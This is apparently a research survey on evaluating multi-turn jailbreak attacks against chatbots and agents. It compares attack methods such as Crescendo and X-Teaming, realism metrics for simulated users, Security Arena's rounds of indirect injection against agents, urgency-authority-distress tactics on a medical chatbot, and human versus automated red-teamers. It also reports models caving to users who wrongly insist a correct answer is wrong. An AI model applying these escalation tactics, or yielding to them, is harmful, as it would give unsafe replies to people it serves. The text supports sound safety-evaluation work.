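Differences in budget and judge also distort comparisons between attacks. To control for them, *MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, runs five attacks with the same attacker model on the same 159 harmful requests. The attacks are Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker. The last three write a sequence of messages in advance and use the target's replies mainly to fix messages that fail.

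Zhang and colleagues first gave each attack roughly the resources its inventors intended, with up to fifty messages per request. They then limited every attack to ten messages, five turns, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
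|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. Its success rate rose slightly under the limited budget, probably by chance, but it clearly did not need the extra messages. ActorBreaker lost more than half of its success because it normally starts again with a different idea when the first one fails. X-Teaming also depends on having other plans to try. Foot-in-the-Door's success depended very heavily on the judge and little on the budget. The ranking also varies with the target. Against GPT-5 under the strictest conditions, X-Teaming came first with 25.2%, compared with 18.3% for Crescendo. The limits make the comparison fairer, but Zhang and colleagues did not derive them from human behaviour.

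To find out which parts of an attack contribute most to its success, the researchers replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with their counterparts from other attacks, using GPT-4o as the target. Replacing the component that writes the messages had the largest effect, and every substitute for it reduced success substantially. Changing the rules for rewriting a failed message, or for deciding when to retry, had a more moderate effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming are the only two of the five attacks that write each message after reading the previous reply, which may explain their lead. But their message writers also differ from the others in other ways, and the researchers had to simplify several components to make them fit together.

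Having many plans helped X-Teaming less than its design would suggest. Zhang and colleagues compared its prepared plans with repeated runs of Crescendo's single tactic, in which the attacker model chose its words with more randomness. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming took longer to reach about the same rate. X-Teaming's opening messages were somewhat more varied, but over whole conversations the two methods were almost equally varied. This is an early sign that attackers with different plans can converge on similar tactics.

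The researchers also combined Crescendo's method of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewriting and retrying. The combination outperformed both original methods on 19 of 21 target models. Crescendo alone did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best procedure for choosing the next message depends on the target model.

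## How can realism be measured?

Crescendo, X-Teaming and GOAT choose their messages by rules designed to obtain harmful replies, which doesn't establish whether the messages resemble a human attacker's. To measure that resemblance, researchers need records of both human and simulated conversations. The result depends on how they collect those records and which kind of realism they measure.

### Shared openings and separate conversations

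A next-message comparison starts from a real conversation. The researcher cuts it off after one of the chatbot's replies, gives the simulator everything up to that point (the prefix), and compares the simulator's next message with the one the person sent. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this with 2,000 English conversations from WildChat. They gave nine models the opening message and first reply of each conversation and asked for the user's next message, or a signal that the user had left. They then compared the 828,000 simulated responses with the originals on 21 measures.

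The simulator and the person have read the same text, but the person could have written many other messages. Ivey and colleagues therefore had twelve other people do the same task as the simulators for 1,273 messages. These people matched the original users' vocabulary, meaning and style no better than the models did, although they came closer in grammar and were better at predicting who would leave. A low score in this design partly reflects how unpredictable people are.

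A simulated user's message can be sensible and still be a bad prediction of what a real person would write. In a case from *MIMESIS* (2026), a chatbot told an English learner that it had corrected some missing commas when it had not. The learner accepted this and carried on chatting, but three leading models playing the learner pointed out the mistake.

The alternative is to give people and simulators the same task and have each complete a whole conversation with the same target. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. Complete conversations show how small differences accumulate, when users stop and whether the agent succeeds. But once two conversations have diverged, it is hard to tell whether the simulator reacted differently or was reacting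 to a different reply. The human side of the comparison is also partly simulated, because the participants were playing a role. Someone requesting a refund in the study, for example, had not actually lost any money.

A simulator's measured performance in complete conversations can depend heavily on the target assistant. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) paired one simulator with assistants that had different reply styles. The simulator completed 62.8% of workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant restated what it had just tried, which reminded the simulator of its own earlier steps.

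### Telling real conversations from simulated ones

The most direct test of surface realism is to show a judge one real and one simulated conversation and ask which is real. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a perfect simulator should keep the judge near that level. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores simulators by how far the judge's accuracy is from 50% in either direction, because a judge who is right only 20% of the time has also noticed a difference but consistently mistakes the simulator for the person.

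An accuracy near 50% is weak evidence of realism if the sample is small or the judge is careless. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 58% is compatible with guessing. Accuracy also depends on how much text the judge sees. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to recognise simulated users of a mental health chatbot. Against one simulator, a classifier was right 53% of the time after a single user message and 80% after ten, presumably because repetition and odd changes of topic take time to appear. Human judges who read the same conversations were right 64% of the time.

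For simulated attackers, the simulated and real conversations in each pair should also match in subject. If every simulated conversation is an attack and most of the real ones are about homework, a classifier can reach high accuracy from the subject alone, without learning how attackers write.

Judging conversations one pair at a time can miss a lack of variety. A simulator that always sends the same convincing message might fool a judge who sees it once. MAUVE, a measure from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, addresses this by comparing whole collections of text. Its building block is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* is the distribution of human texts and *Q* the distribution of simulated ones,

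KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

The sum runs over all possible texts *x*. It is zero when the distributions are identical and large when the simulator rarely writes things that people often write. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives a measure that is large when the simulator often writes things that people rarely write.

If people write something that the simulator never writes, the first divergence is infinite. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two, *R* = *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*Q*, where *λ* lies between 0 and 1. For each value of *λ*, they plot the point (exp(−*c* KL(*Q* ‖ *R*)), exp(−*c* KL(*P* ‖ *R*))), where *c* is a scaling constant. The points form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The score is at most 1, and equals 1 only when the distributions are identical.

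Nobody can list every possible text, so the calculation is approximate. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers representing its features, and an algorithm sorts these lists into clusters. The formula then compares the share of human texts that fall in each cluster with the share of simulated texts that do, so it misses any differences between texts in the same cluster.

The score also doesn't reflect the order of events if the texts are single messages, as they are in Zhu and colleagues' study. Shuffling a simulator's messages among its conversations would leave the score unchanged, even if the simulated customers then thanked the refund bot for refusing a refund and swore at it for granting one.

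### Comparing what users do

To measure behavioural realism, researchers define a set of actions, label each message with the action it contains, and compare how often real people and simulators take each action. Suppose that after a refusal, 50% of real customers leave, 30% rephrase and 20% insist, while the simulator never leaves, rephrases 60% of the time and insists 40% of the time. If *P* is the distribution of the customers' actions and *Q* is the simulator's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is infinite because the simulator never leaves, but KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is log 2, or about 0.69. A KL figure therefore needs a stated direction, and an action missing from a small sample by chance can make it infinite.

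Total variation distance avoids both problems. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the frequencies, ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, and ranges from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.5, so half the simulated customers would have to act differently for the frequencies to match.

RealSim, the framework in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compares distributions of this kind on most of its eight dimensions. It starts from about 1,000 real conversations in 16 fields, including health, travel and job applications. A model summarises each user's task, and a simulator pursues the same task with a chatbot. Models and other software then label both sets of conversations. RealSim uses total variation distance to compare the categories for intent, feedback, emotion and personal details. It compares counts of turns, words and errors using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the simulated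 values would have to shift to match the real distribution. The remaining dimensions use simpler comparisons, such as readability scores for language and similarity of meaning for what users seem to know.

One of its results shows why comparing averages is not enough. GPT-5.2, playing a persona written for each task, averaged 7.01 turns per conversation, the same as real users. But its turn counts would need to change by an average of 1.23 turns to match the real distribution, and it wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. It also didn't hold longer conversations in the fields where real users did. The correlation across fields was −0.28, although 16 fields are too few to establish that the true value is negative.

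The simulators that relied on prompting alone gave far more positive feedback than real users and disclosed more personal details. Task-specific personas made the excess disclosure worse. For GPT-5.2, they raised the distance from real users on personal details from 58.0 to 91.5 on RealSim's 100-point scale. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest on intent, feedback and personal details. It had an advantage, because its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied part of the test.

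These findings concern persistent, mostly harmless users. RealSim includes only conversations in which someone pursued a task for at least four turns, and it makes simulators continue for that long, so it can't measure how many people leave after one refusal. It also excludes the part of WildChat labelled as toxic. Applying it to simulated attackers would require a different set of human conversations.

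Two groups of people also differ from each other, so the gap between people and simulators should be compared with the gap between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues repeated their study with three groups. For each behaviour, they compared the human rate *H* with the simulated rate *M* using the Dice coefficient, 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*). If 10% of human messages and 5% of simulated ones contained a complaint, the score would be 67. They combined these scores with measures of task success and user ratings in an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It scored 88 for its reactions to errors but only 45 for communication style, so the index is a poor guide to any particular behaviour.

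Another check is whether the simulated user keeps to its role. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a judge model to apply a rubric to hostile simulated users, and the judge largely agreed with two human annotators on 100 conversations. Such a rubric can expose a broken simulator, but a simulator could pass without behaving much like a person.

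### Measuring how reactions change

Action frequencies do not show what prompted each action. To measure response sensitivity, the researcher picks one behaviour and two kinds of reply, and calculates how much the behaviour changes between them:

Δ = P(behaviour | reply A) − P(behaviour | reply B).

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* calculates this change for people and for a simulator, and defines the gap as *D* = Δ(simulated) − Δ(real). Using next-message comparisons, it finds a negative gap for its main simulator. In an invented example, the refund bot gives attackers refusals and partial answers equally often, and the table shows how often they insist.

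| | After a refusal | After a partial answer | Average | Change (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attackers | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Simulator | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The averages match perfectly, yet *D* is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40.

*D* can miss a simulator that insists too often overall, which an average would detect. For example, a simulator that insists after 80% of refusals and 40% of partial answers has a *D* of zero, although both rates are far too high. Because *D* combines four rates, it is also hard to estimate precisely. With 100 independent observations behind each rate in the table, the 95% margin of error is about 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,350 observations per rate.

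The table also shows how a simulation can match averages without matching effects. The simulator insists 20 points too rarely after refusals and 20 points too often after partial answers. These errors cancel in the average, but they make the difference between the two rates wrong by 40 points.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether language models that predict individual people's answers accurately also predict the effects of interventions accurately. It used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of eleven interventions about climate change or none. The experiment measured their beliefs, support for policies, and effort in a task that got real trees planted. Three small language models were given each participant's profile and answered as that person. Their individual answers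 were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points of two regression models. But they misjudged the interventions' effects by about 9 points on average, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

Choosing a prompt for its realism could make the estimated effects less accurate. Showing the models how similar people had answered gave the most accurate individual answers for all three, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Across countries, the rank correlation between error in individual answers and error in estimated effects was only 0.10. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship between these errors in two further experiments.

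The researchers trace part of the problem to how models link attitudes to actions. Belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with effort in the tree-planting task among people, but 0.39 in one model's simulated answers, as if the model had partly inferred what people would do from what they believed. The study used surveys on one topic and lightweight models, so its figures may not apply to conversations with chatbots. Its central argument still applies, because a simulation can be fairly accurate within each of two conditions and still be wrong about the effect, which is the difference between them.

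Even the simulator's own change in behaviour can be misleading. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model fills in whatever a persona leaves open, using everything in the conversation, including the reply under test. If a health chatbot gives technical advice, the model may start to play a serious athlete, while general advice may lead it to play someone less active. Similarly, a refusal that mentions fraud might lead the model to play a fraudster. The measured change would then combine a reaction to the reply with a switch to a different person.

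To check whether a simulated user remains the same person across conditions, Lin and colleagues ask it about something the reply could not have altered, such as race, and measure the total variation distance between the answers in each condition. A large distance suggests that the person has changed, but random sampling alone produces some distance, and a badly chosen question can miss a change.

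Human logs have a similar problem, because people who receive refusals may be more stubborn than people who receive partial answers. The prefix shows a simulator their requests but not how stubborn they are, so *D* may count a difference between the two groups of people as a flaw in the simulator. Kireyev's comparison of near-identical requests reduces this problem but leaves fewer conversations to study.

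A simulator can also react to changes that people would ignore. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, therefore checks whether the simulated user behaves the same when a reply changes in wording but not in content.

### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

Predictive validity requires several target models. The researcher measures each target's failure rate with simulated users (*x*) and with real people (*y*), then calculates the correlation

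*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² Σ(*y* − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the targets. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between a target's two ranks and *n* is the number of targets.

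Neither correlation shows whether the simulated failure rates are too high or too low overall. If three chatbots fail with 2%, 4% and 10% of real users, and with 6%, 12% and 30% of simulated ones, both correlations are 1, though the simulation triples every failure rate. The simulation would be good enough for choosing the safest of the three chatbots, but not for estimating how much harm it will cause.

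A calibration error directly measures the gap between an agent's success rates with simulated and human users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks by difficulty and calculates Σ *w* |*s*(human) − *s*(simulated)|, where *s* is the agent's success rate in a group and *w* is the group's share of the human conversations. Taking absolute values prevents overestimates and underestimates from cancelling. For example, simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks (0%, compared with 30.8% with Americans) and overestimated it on one group of moderately difficult tasks (60%, compared with 39% with Americans).

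Some of this pattern may be due to chance. The researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and an agent that normally succeeds 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all five.

A correlation across a dozen targets is very uncertain, because each target supplies only one data point, no matter how many conversations it takes part in. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.8 across twelve targets has a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.94. With 100 targets, the interval would be about 0.72 to 0.86. Zhu and colleagues had 14 chatbot configurations, which is a lot for this kind of study.

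Dou and colleagues had people rate nine assistants, then split each assistant's results by task difficulty or document type to get 27 data points. The three points for each assistant are not independent, so the 27 points provide less information than ratings of 27 separate assistants would.

A few unusual targets can also dominate the result. In Dou and colleagues' writing task, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak Phi-3 models, so a simulator could achieve a good correlation largely by rating those two low. With very few targets, even a correct ranking is weak evidence of realism, because there are few possible orders (only 24 for four targets). In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four chatbots, and GPT-4o repeated the experiment in the role of each person. The simulation recovered the broad ranking but predicted individual judgements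 poorly.

Matching outcomes can also hide differences in the conversations that led to them. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found that simulated customers had broken their instructions in 24.4% of an agent's successful conversations, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the success rate, but it saved the agent about one step per successful conversation, so the test was less demanding of the agent's ability to ask the right questions.

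In safety tests, real failures may be rare, which makes realism harder to measure. If a chatbot causes harm in one conversation in a thousand, a sample of 2,000 real conversations will contain two failures on average, and about 14% of such samples will contain none. Random variation in the real failure rate can then make a good simulator look like a poor predictor, and adding more simulated conversations won't reduce that variation.

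## How much does it matter that follow-ups react to the replies?

A scripted follow-up ignores the target's reply, so two bots that receive identical messages may be taking different tests. "So when will the money arrive?" is a natural question if the refund bot has just approved the refund, but a bluff or a sign of confusion if it has refused. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn research, calls tests with scripted follow-ups static.

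Developers of booking systems faced this problem before people began attacking chatbots. They often tested a new system by feeding it the user's side of a recorded conversation, in which the user had been replying to someone else. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) found that this made the dialogues incoherent. When a user simulator replaced the recordings, every system scored higher and a different system ranked first.

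Recorded user messages can quickly stop fitting the conversation. *Tokengeist* (2026) replays conversations with AI agents, keeping the user's messages but having a model write new agent turns. For 16% to 20% of those turns, the model needed an extra instruction to make the same kind of move as the original agent. Without it, the model typically used a tool where the original agent had asked the user for a missing detail, so the user's next message would have answered a question the model hadn't asked.

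Messages written for one model can also distort another model's score. *TurnFlow* (2026) reused simulated users' messages across models and found that this could greatly raise or lower scores, so the results depended on which model the messages came from. In a safety test, a message that doesn't fit the target's last reply could likewise waste the attacker's turn or make the target more likely to respond unsafely.

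### Fifteen attempts at the same agent

Jain and colleagues built a benchmark called Security Arena to measure what an attacker can learn from earlier attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, an AI agent has a task and the attacker controls part of what the agent reads. For example, one agent decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. A program then checks whether the agent accepted a paper whose review scores were too low. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and stops at its first success.

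Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself. Each pairing had five attempts, or "battles", per scenario, for a total of 945. In the first round, the attackers succeeded in none of the battles against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. By the fifteenth, they had succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The overall success rate was 5.1% after five rounds, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen, so it was still rising at the round limit.

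Retrying would have raised these rates even if the attackers had learned nothing. If every round had independently succeeded as often as the first, about 5% of battles would have had a success within 15 rounds. That estimate is rough because it rests on only three first-round successes.

A separate experiment gave all attackers 15 attempts but hid the history from half of them. Attackers that could see the history succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while those that could not succeeded in none. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that reading the target's replies helped, because the history also included the attacker's own earlier messages and feedback from the program that checked for success. An attacker without any of this may write nearly the same message 15 times. A third group that could see only its own messages would have separated the benefit of avoiding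 repetition from the benefit of reading replies.

Attackers also need skill to use the history. Opus achieved 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 achieved two, although each had the same number of battles. In the main experiment, Opus succeeded as an attacker in 16.8% of battles, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%.

### Replaying an attack on another model

Jain and colleagues tested how much successful attacks depend on the model they were developed against. They used frozen replay, which means resending recorded attack messages unchanged, to run 62 successful attacks three times against each of the three models. The attacks succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the original target and in 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two models. The table shows the success rate for each combination.

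| Target of the original attack | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 attacks) | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (12 attacks) | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 attacks) | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

Every message went to a fresh session and did not need to fit an earlier reply, so broken conversations can't explain the low transfer. The attackers had developed these messages by trial and error on one model, probably fitting them to that model's weaknesses. Selection also contributes to the gap, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on the original target. Such attacks would probably do better there even if the attackers had never adapted.

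The exception is that attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked about as well on Gemini as Gemini's own did. Gemini's attacks did not work as well on GPT-5.4 as GPT-5.4's own, so one model's attacks can be a good test of a second model even when the second model's attacks are a poor test of the first. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 12 attacks came from GPT-5.4 and each row has a different mix of scenarios.

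### When the target remembers too

In Security Arena, the target normally starts a fresh session in every round, so only the attacker remembers earlier rounds. This resembles a kettle customer who opens a new chat after every refusal, at a shop whose bot keeps no record of earlier chats. It is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a customer keeps arguing in the same chat.

In three scenarios with Opus as the attacker, Jain and colleagues gave the target a memory of earlier rounds and left the attacker's instructions unchanged. This cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% (31 of 54 battles) to 31.5% (17 of 54). Most of the drop came from one scenario, in which an agent extracts tasks from a meeting transcript that the attacker has partly written. Successes fell from 13 to one in that scenario, but only from 18 to 16 in the other two combined. Memory may help a target notice that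 someone keeps submitting altered versions of the same document, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps in general.

The attacker's instructions mattered at least as much. In the comparison above, the attacker was told that the target would forget each round, which was false once the target had a memory. Correcting the instructions so that the attacker planned for one continuous conversation lowered its success further, to 14.8%. The corrected instructions may have been worse in general, because the attacker also did badly with them against a target without memory (3.7%). But Crescendo relies on the target remembering the earlier conversation, so these results don't settle whether memory generally helps the attacker or the target.

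### Scripts and adaptation within one conversation

In one study of fraud, adapting the follow-ups to the model's replies made almost no difference. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and GPT-5.4-mini, in the role of fraud analyst. After each message, the model had to reject it, ask a question or comply. In the single-turn test, the model saw only the last message of a fraud. In the replay test, it received up to four messages from an existing script. In the adaptive test, software rewrote every message after the first according to the model's previous action.

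The main score is the share of frauds the model had rejected by a given round, averaged over the four rounds, so a higher score means earlier rejection. The score was 0.775 in the single-turn test, 0.847 in the replay test and 0.838 in the adaptive test. The models complied with 7.5% of the frauds in each multi-round test. Over 80 conversations, the adaptive attacker delayed rejection by a total of three rounds compared with the replayed script.

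The design limited how much adaptation could matter. Both tests began with the same message, and the first rejection ended the conversation. Since the models rejected 62 of the 80 frauds immediately, adaptation could affect at most 18. The attacker also received only the label "reject", "ask" or "comply", so it treated a suspicious question the same as one from a nearly persuaded target. Jiang and colleagues describe it as "a benchmark attacker rather than a human strategic adversary". The models were also quick to reject conversations in general, including 36% of the harmless ones in the replay test. This kind of adaptation therefore added little against these targets, but scammers may still gain from reacting to replies.

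*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) let conversations continue after a refusal. It added three follow-ups to each of 466 questions, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound, that could lead a medical chatbot to give harmful answers. One attacker used fixed messages that claimed urgency, then medical authority, then emotional distress. Another kept that order but rewrote each message after reading the reply. A third read the whole conversation and chose its tactics freely. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe reply at each turn.

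| Attacker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Rewritten template | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| Free adaptation | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |

Rewriting the messages to fit the replies gained only one percentage point by the last turn, while free adaptation gained 20 points over the fixed template. Sheoran and Hao conclude that choosing the right tactic matters far more than polishing the wording. However, the free attacker gained its whole advantage in its first follow-up, and about half of those follow-ups only restated the request with no recognisable strategy, which a script could also do. The template's sequence of urgency, authority and distress may have suited this target poorly, and if so, a better script would have closed much of the gap. Replaying the free attacker's messages in new conversations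 would have tested this. The attacker and the judge were also the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the judge may have scored its own attacks too generously.

The same free attacker did badly against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unsafe replies fell from 31.8% at the first turn to 4.1% at the fourth, when Claude explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 38.8% of its replies. Sheoran and Hao didn't try the templates on Claude, so we can't tell whether they would have done better or worse than the free attacker. Persistence appeared to help the attacker against GPT-4.1-mini but hurt it against Claude, so testing only one of the models would have been misleading.

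Adaptation can also change how soon a failure occurs without changing how often. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated patients talk to three models for up to 20 turns. They counted violations by the models, such as promising a patient that nothing would go wrong. Violations occurred in 87.3% of conversations when patients followed a planned escalation and in 88% when patients adapted to the replies. On average, violations came at turn 9.21 with the plan and at turn 4.64 with adaptation.

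That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adaptation on speed. The plans were slow by design, with one spending its first six turns on the stresses of working in a café, while the adaptive patients had instructions to reach the violation sooner. Still, the study shows that the conclusion can depend on the turn limit. The two methods look equally effective with 20 turns, but with five the adaptive patients would probably have looked far more dangerous.

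### The case for scripts

Scripts make it easy to see what has changed between two tests. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, includes six three-turn scenarios whose user messages are identical for every model and condition, so any difference in the results must come from the assistant's side. In one, a user reports sudden stroke-like symptoms, and the reply must begin by telling them to seek emergency care, which a program can check. *PresenceBench* also runs conversations with a reactive simulated user, but treats some of the outcomes, such as the number of turns needed, as diagnostic information rather than benchmark results.

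Scripts also require fewer model calls and avoid refusals by the attacker model. The 945 live battles in Security Arena took at least 26,378 model calls, about 28 per battle. The 558 replay trials took about 3,900, or seven each, partly because no attacker model had to write anything. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker, it declined to write 54% of the final messages. Their software sent these refusals to the target as if a patient had written them, which made the target look safer than it was.

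However, a fixed script does not guarantee the same result each time. In Security Arena, about a third of the replays failed against the same model that the attack had originally beaten. Live attacks can produce fairly repeatable results, even though their wording changes. Jain and colleagues ran one set of live attacks in three batches of 30 battles per target. The attacks succeeded 6, 8 and 10 times against Opus, 9, 10 and 9 times against GPT-5.4, and 18, 20 and 20 times against Gemini. Batches this small could hide moderate changes, but they show no sign that live testing is too erratic to be useful.

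Attacks with the same wording can also put more pressure on some models than on others. In a test built from the attacks developed on Gemini, Gemini would fail about 14 times as often as GPT-5.4. In a test built from the attacks developed on Opus, Gemini would rank as the safest of the three models, although it was the most vulnerable to live attacks. A live attacker uses the same budget and procedure against each target instead of the same words. This is fairer in one respect, but the attacker may still be better at finding some models' weaknesses. Gemini, for example, succeeded in 22.9% of its attacks on itself and 6.7% of its attacks on each of the other models.

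Fixed tests also lose value with time. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) says they allow standardised comparison, but warns that models may have seen them in training or become specialised in passing them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, studied 73 scripted tests from February 2024 in which a user wrongly insists that a model's correct answer is mistaken. Mistral 7B gave in 20.6% of the time. Four other models looked almost immune, giving in at most 1.4% of the time. But when the researchers trained a small attacker model by trial and error on each target, it made those four give in 18% to 52% of the time.

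This success came from learning about the target over many conversations, using up to a few thousand queries, and not necessarily from reacting to each reply. Against Qwen3-8B, the attacker that sent a single message ended up learning what was nearly a script for that target, making the same complaint every time and changing only the details.

The trained attackers sometimes did worse than scripts. In a second task, which tested whether models forget a preference that the user has mentioned, the original scripts caused failures 35% to 40% of the time in three of the five targets, compared with 15% to 25% for the trained attackers. The trained attackers did better than the scripts against the two largest models. The task had only 20 test cases, so each case changed a failure rate by five percentage points.

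Some designs combine the two approaches. *Useless but Safe?* fixes the order of the user's moves, such as clarifying a request, and has a model word each move to suit the conversation. This keeps the messages coherent and lets researchers compare the effects of different sequences. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with varied simulated users, mostly gives them the same opening question and a saved first reply, then lets each user respond freely or leave. This makes the users' first reactions comparable, though the conversations diverge afterwards. The weak results of the rewritten medical template suggest that neither compromise makes an attack strong by itself.

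### Finding more failures or behaving more like people

These experiments test whether attackers find more failures when they adapt to the replies, but none of them compares a simulated attacker's reactions with a person's, so they can't show whether simulated attackers adapt the way people do. The evidence that adapting finds more failures is good when an attacker can learn from repeated attempts at the same target, and more mixed within a single conversation.

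Real users react to replies. *PersonaForge* (2026) examined people's sessions with AI agents and found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. It concludes that messages written in advance are not enough for a realistic simulation. But a simulated attacker can react to every reply and still do so in ways that people rarely would. For example, Security Arena's attackers never give up during their 15 rounds, and they receive feedback from the program that decides whether they have won.

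A less adaptive attacker may sometimes be more realistic. Many users paste in a ready-made jailbreak text, and a frozen replay probably models them better than an attacker that rewrites its message after every refusal, even if the replay finds fewer failures.

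## Do automated attackers succeed as often as human ones?

An attacker model could behave unlike any person and still find as many failures as one. Studies disagree about whether people or automated attackers find more. In 2024, human experts did much better than automated attacks, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that its trained attacker did much better than people. Automated attackers have certainly improved, but these studies also gave people and machines different numbers of turns, tries and teammates, which can create a large gap even between equally skilled attackers.

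### Experts with thirty minutes per request

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers attack four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each version had a different defence against jailbreaks. The red-teamers tried to make the model comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and had up to thirty minutes for each request. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. After removing sensitive material, the researchers published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset.

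They also ran six automated attacks on the same requests against three of the defences. In the last column of the table, a request counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

Against the first three defences, people succeeded more often than the combined automated attacks, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Against the fourth, CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, compared with 0% for automated attacks. Li and colleagues took the 0% figure from the CYGNET developers' paper instead of running the attacks themselves.

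The comparison replaced programs with people and also single messages with conversations, because all six programs attacked in one message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, but that doesn't show that people needed the extra turns. To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to test people limited to one message and programs that can hold a conversation. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because its inventors had not yet released the code.

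Later results suggest that the human lead didn't depend on the attackers being human, and that the 2024 study's automated attacks were weak against circuit breakers (the defence labelled RR). Automated Crescendo attacks later succeeded against circuit breakers 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people in the 2024 study. The two studies judged success differently, so the close match may be a coincidence. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that an attacker model trained by trial and error had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

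The six automated attacks had plenty of tries. GCG, in its original form, tests 512 candidate messages at each of 500 steps, far more than anyone could type in thirty minutes. GCG and one other program could also use the model's internal values, which the people could not see. But the people had some freedom that the programs lacked. In their comments, red-teamers mention going back to an earlier point in the conversation after a bad reply, much as Crescendo deletes refusals.

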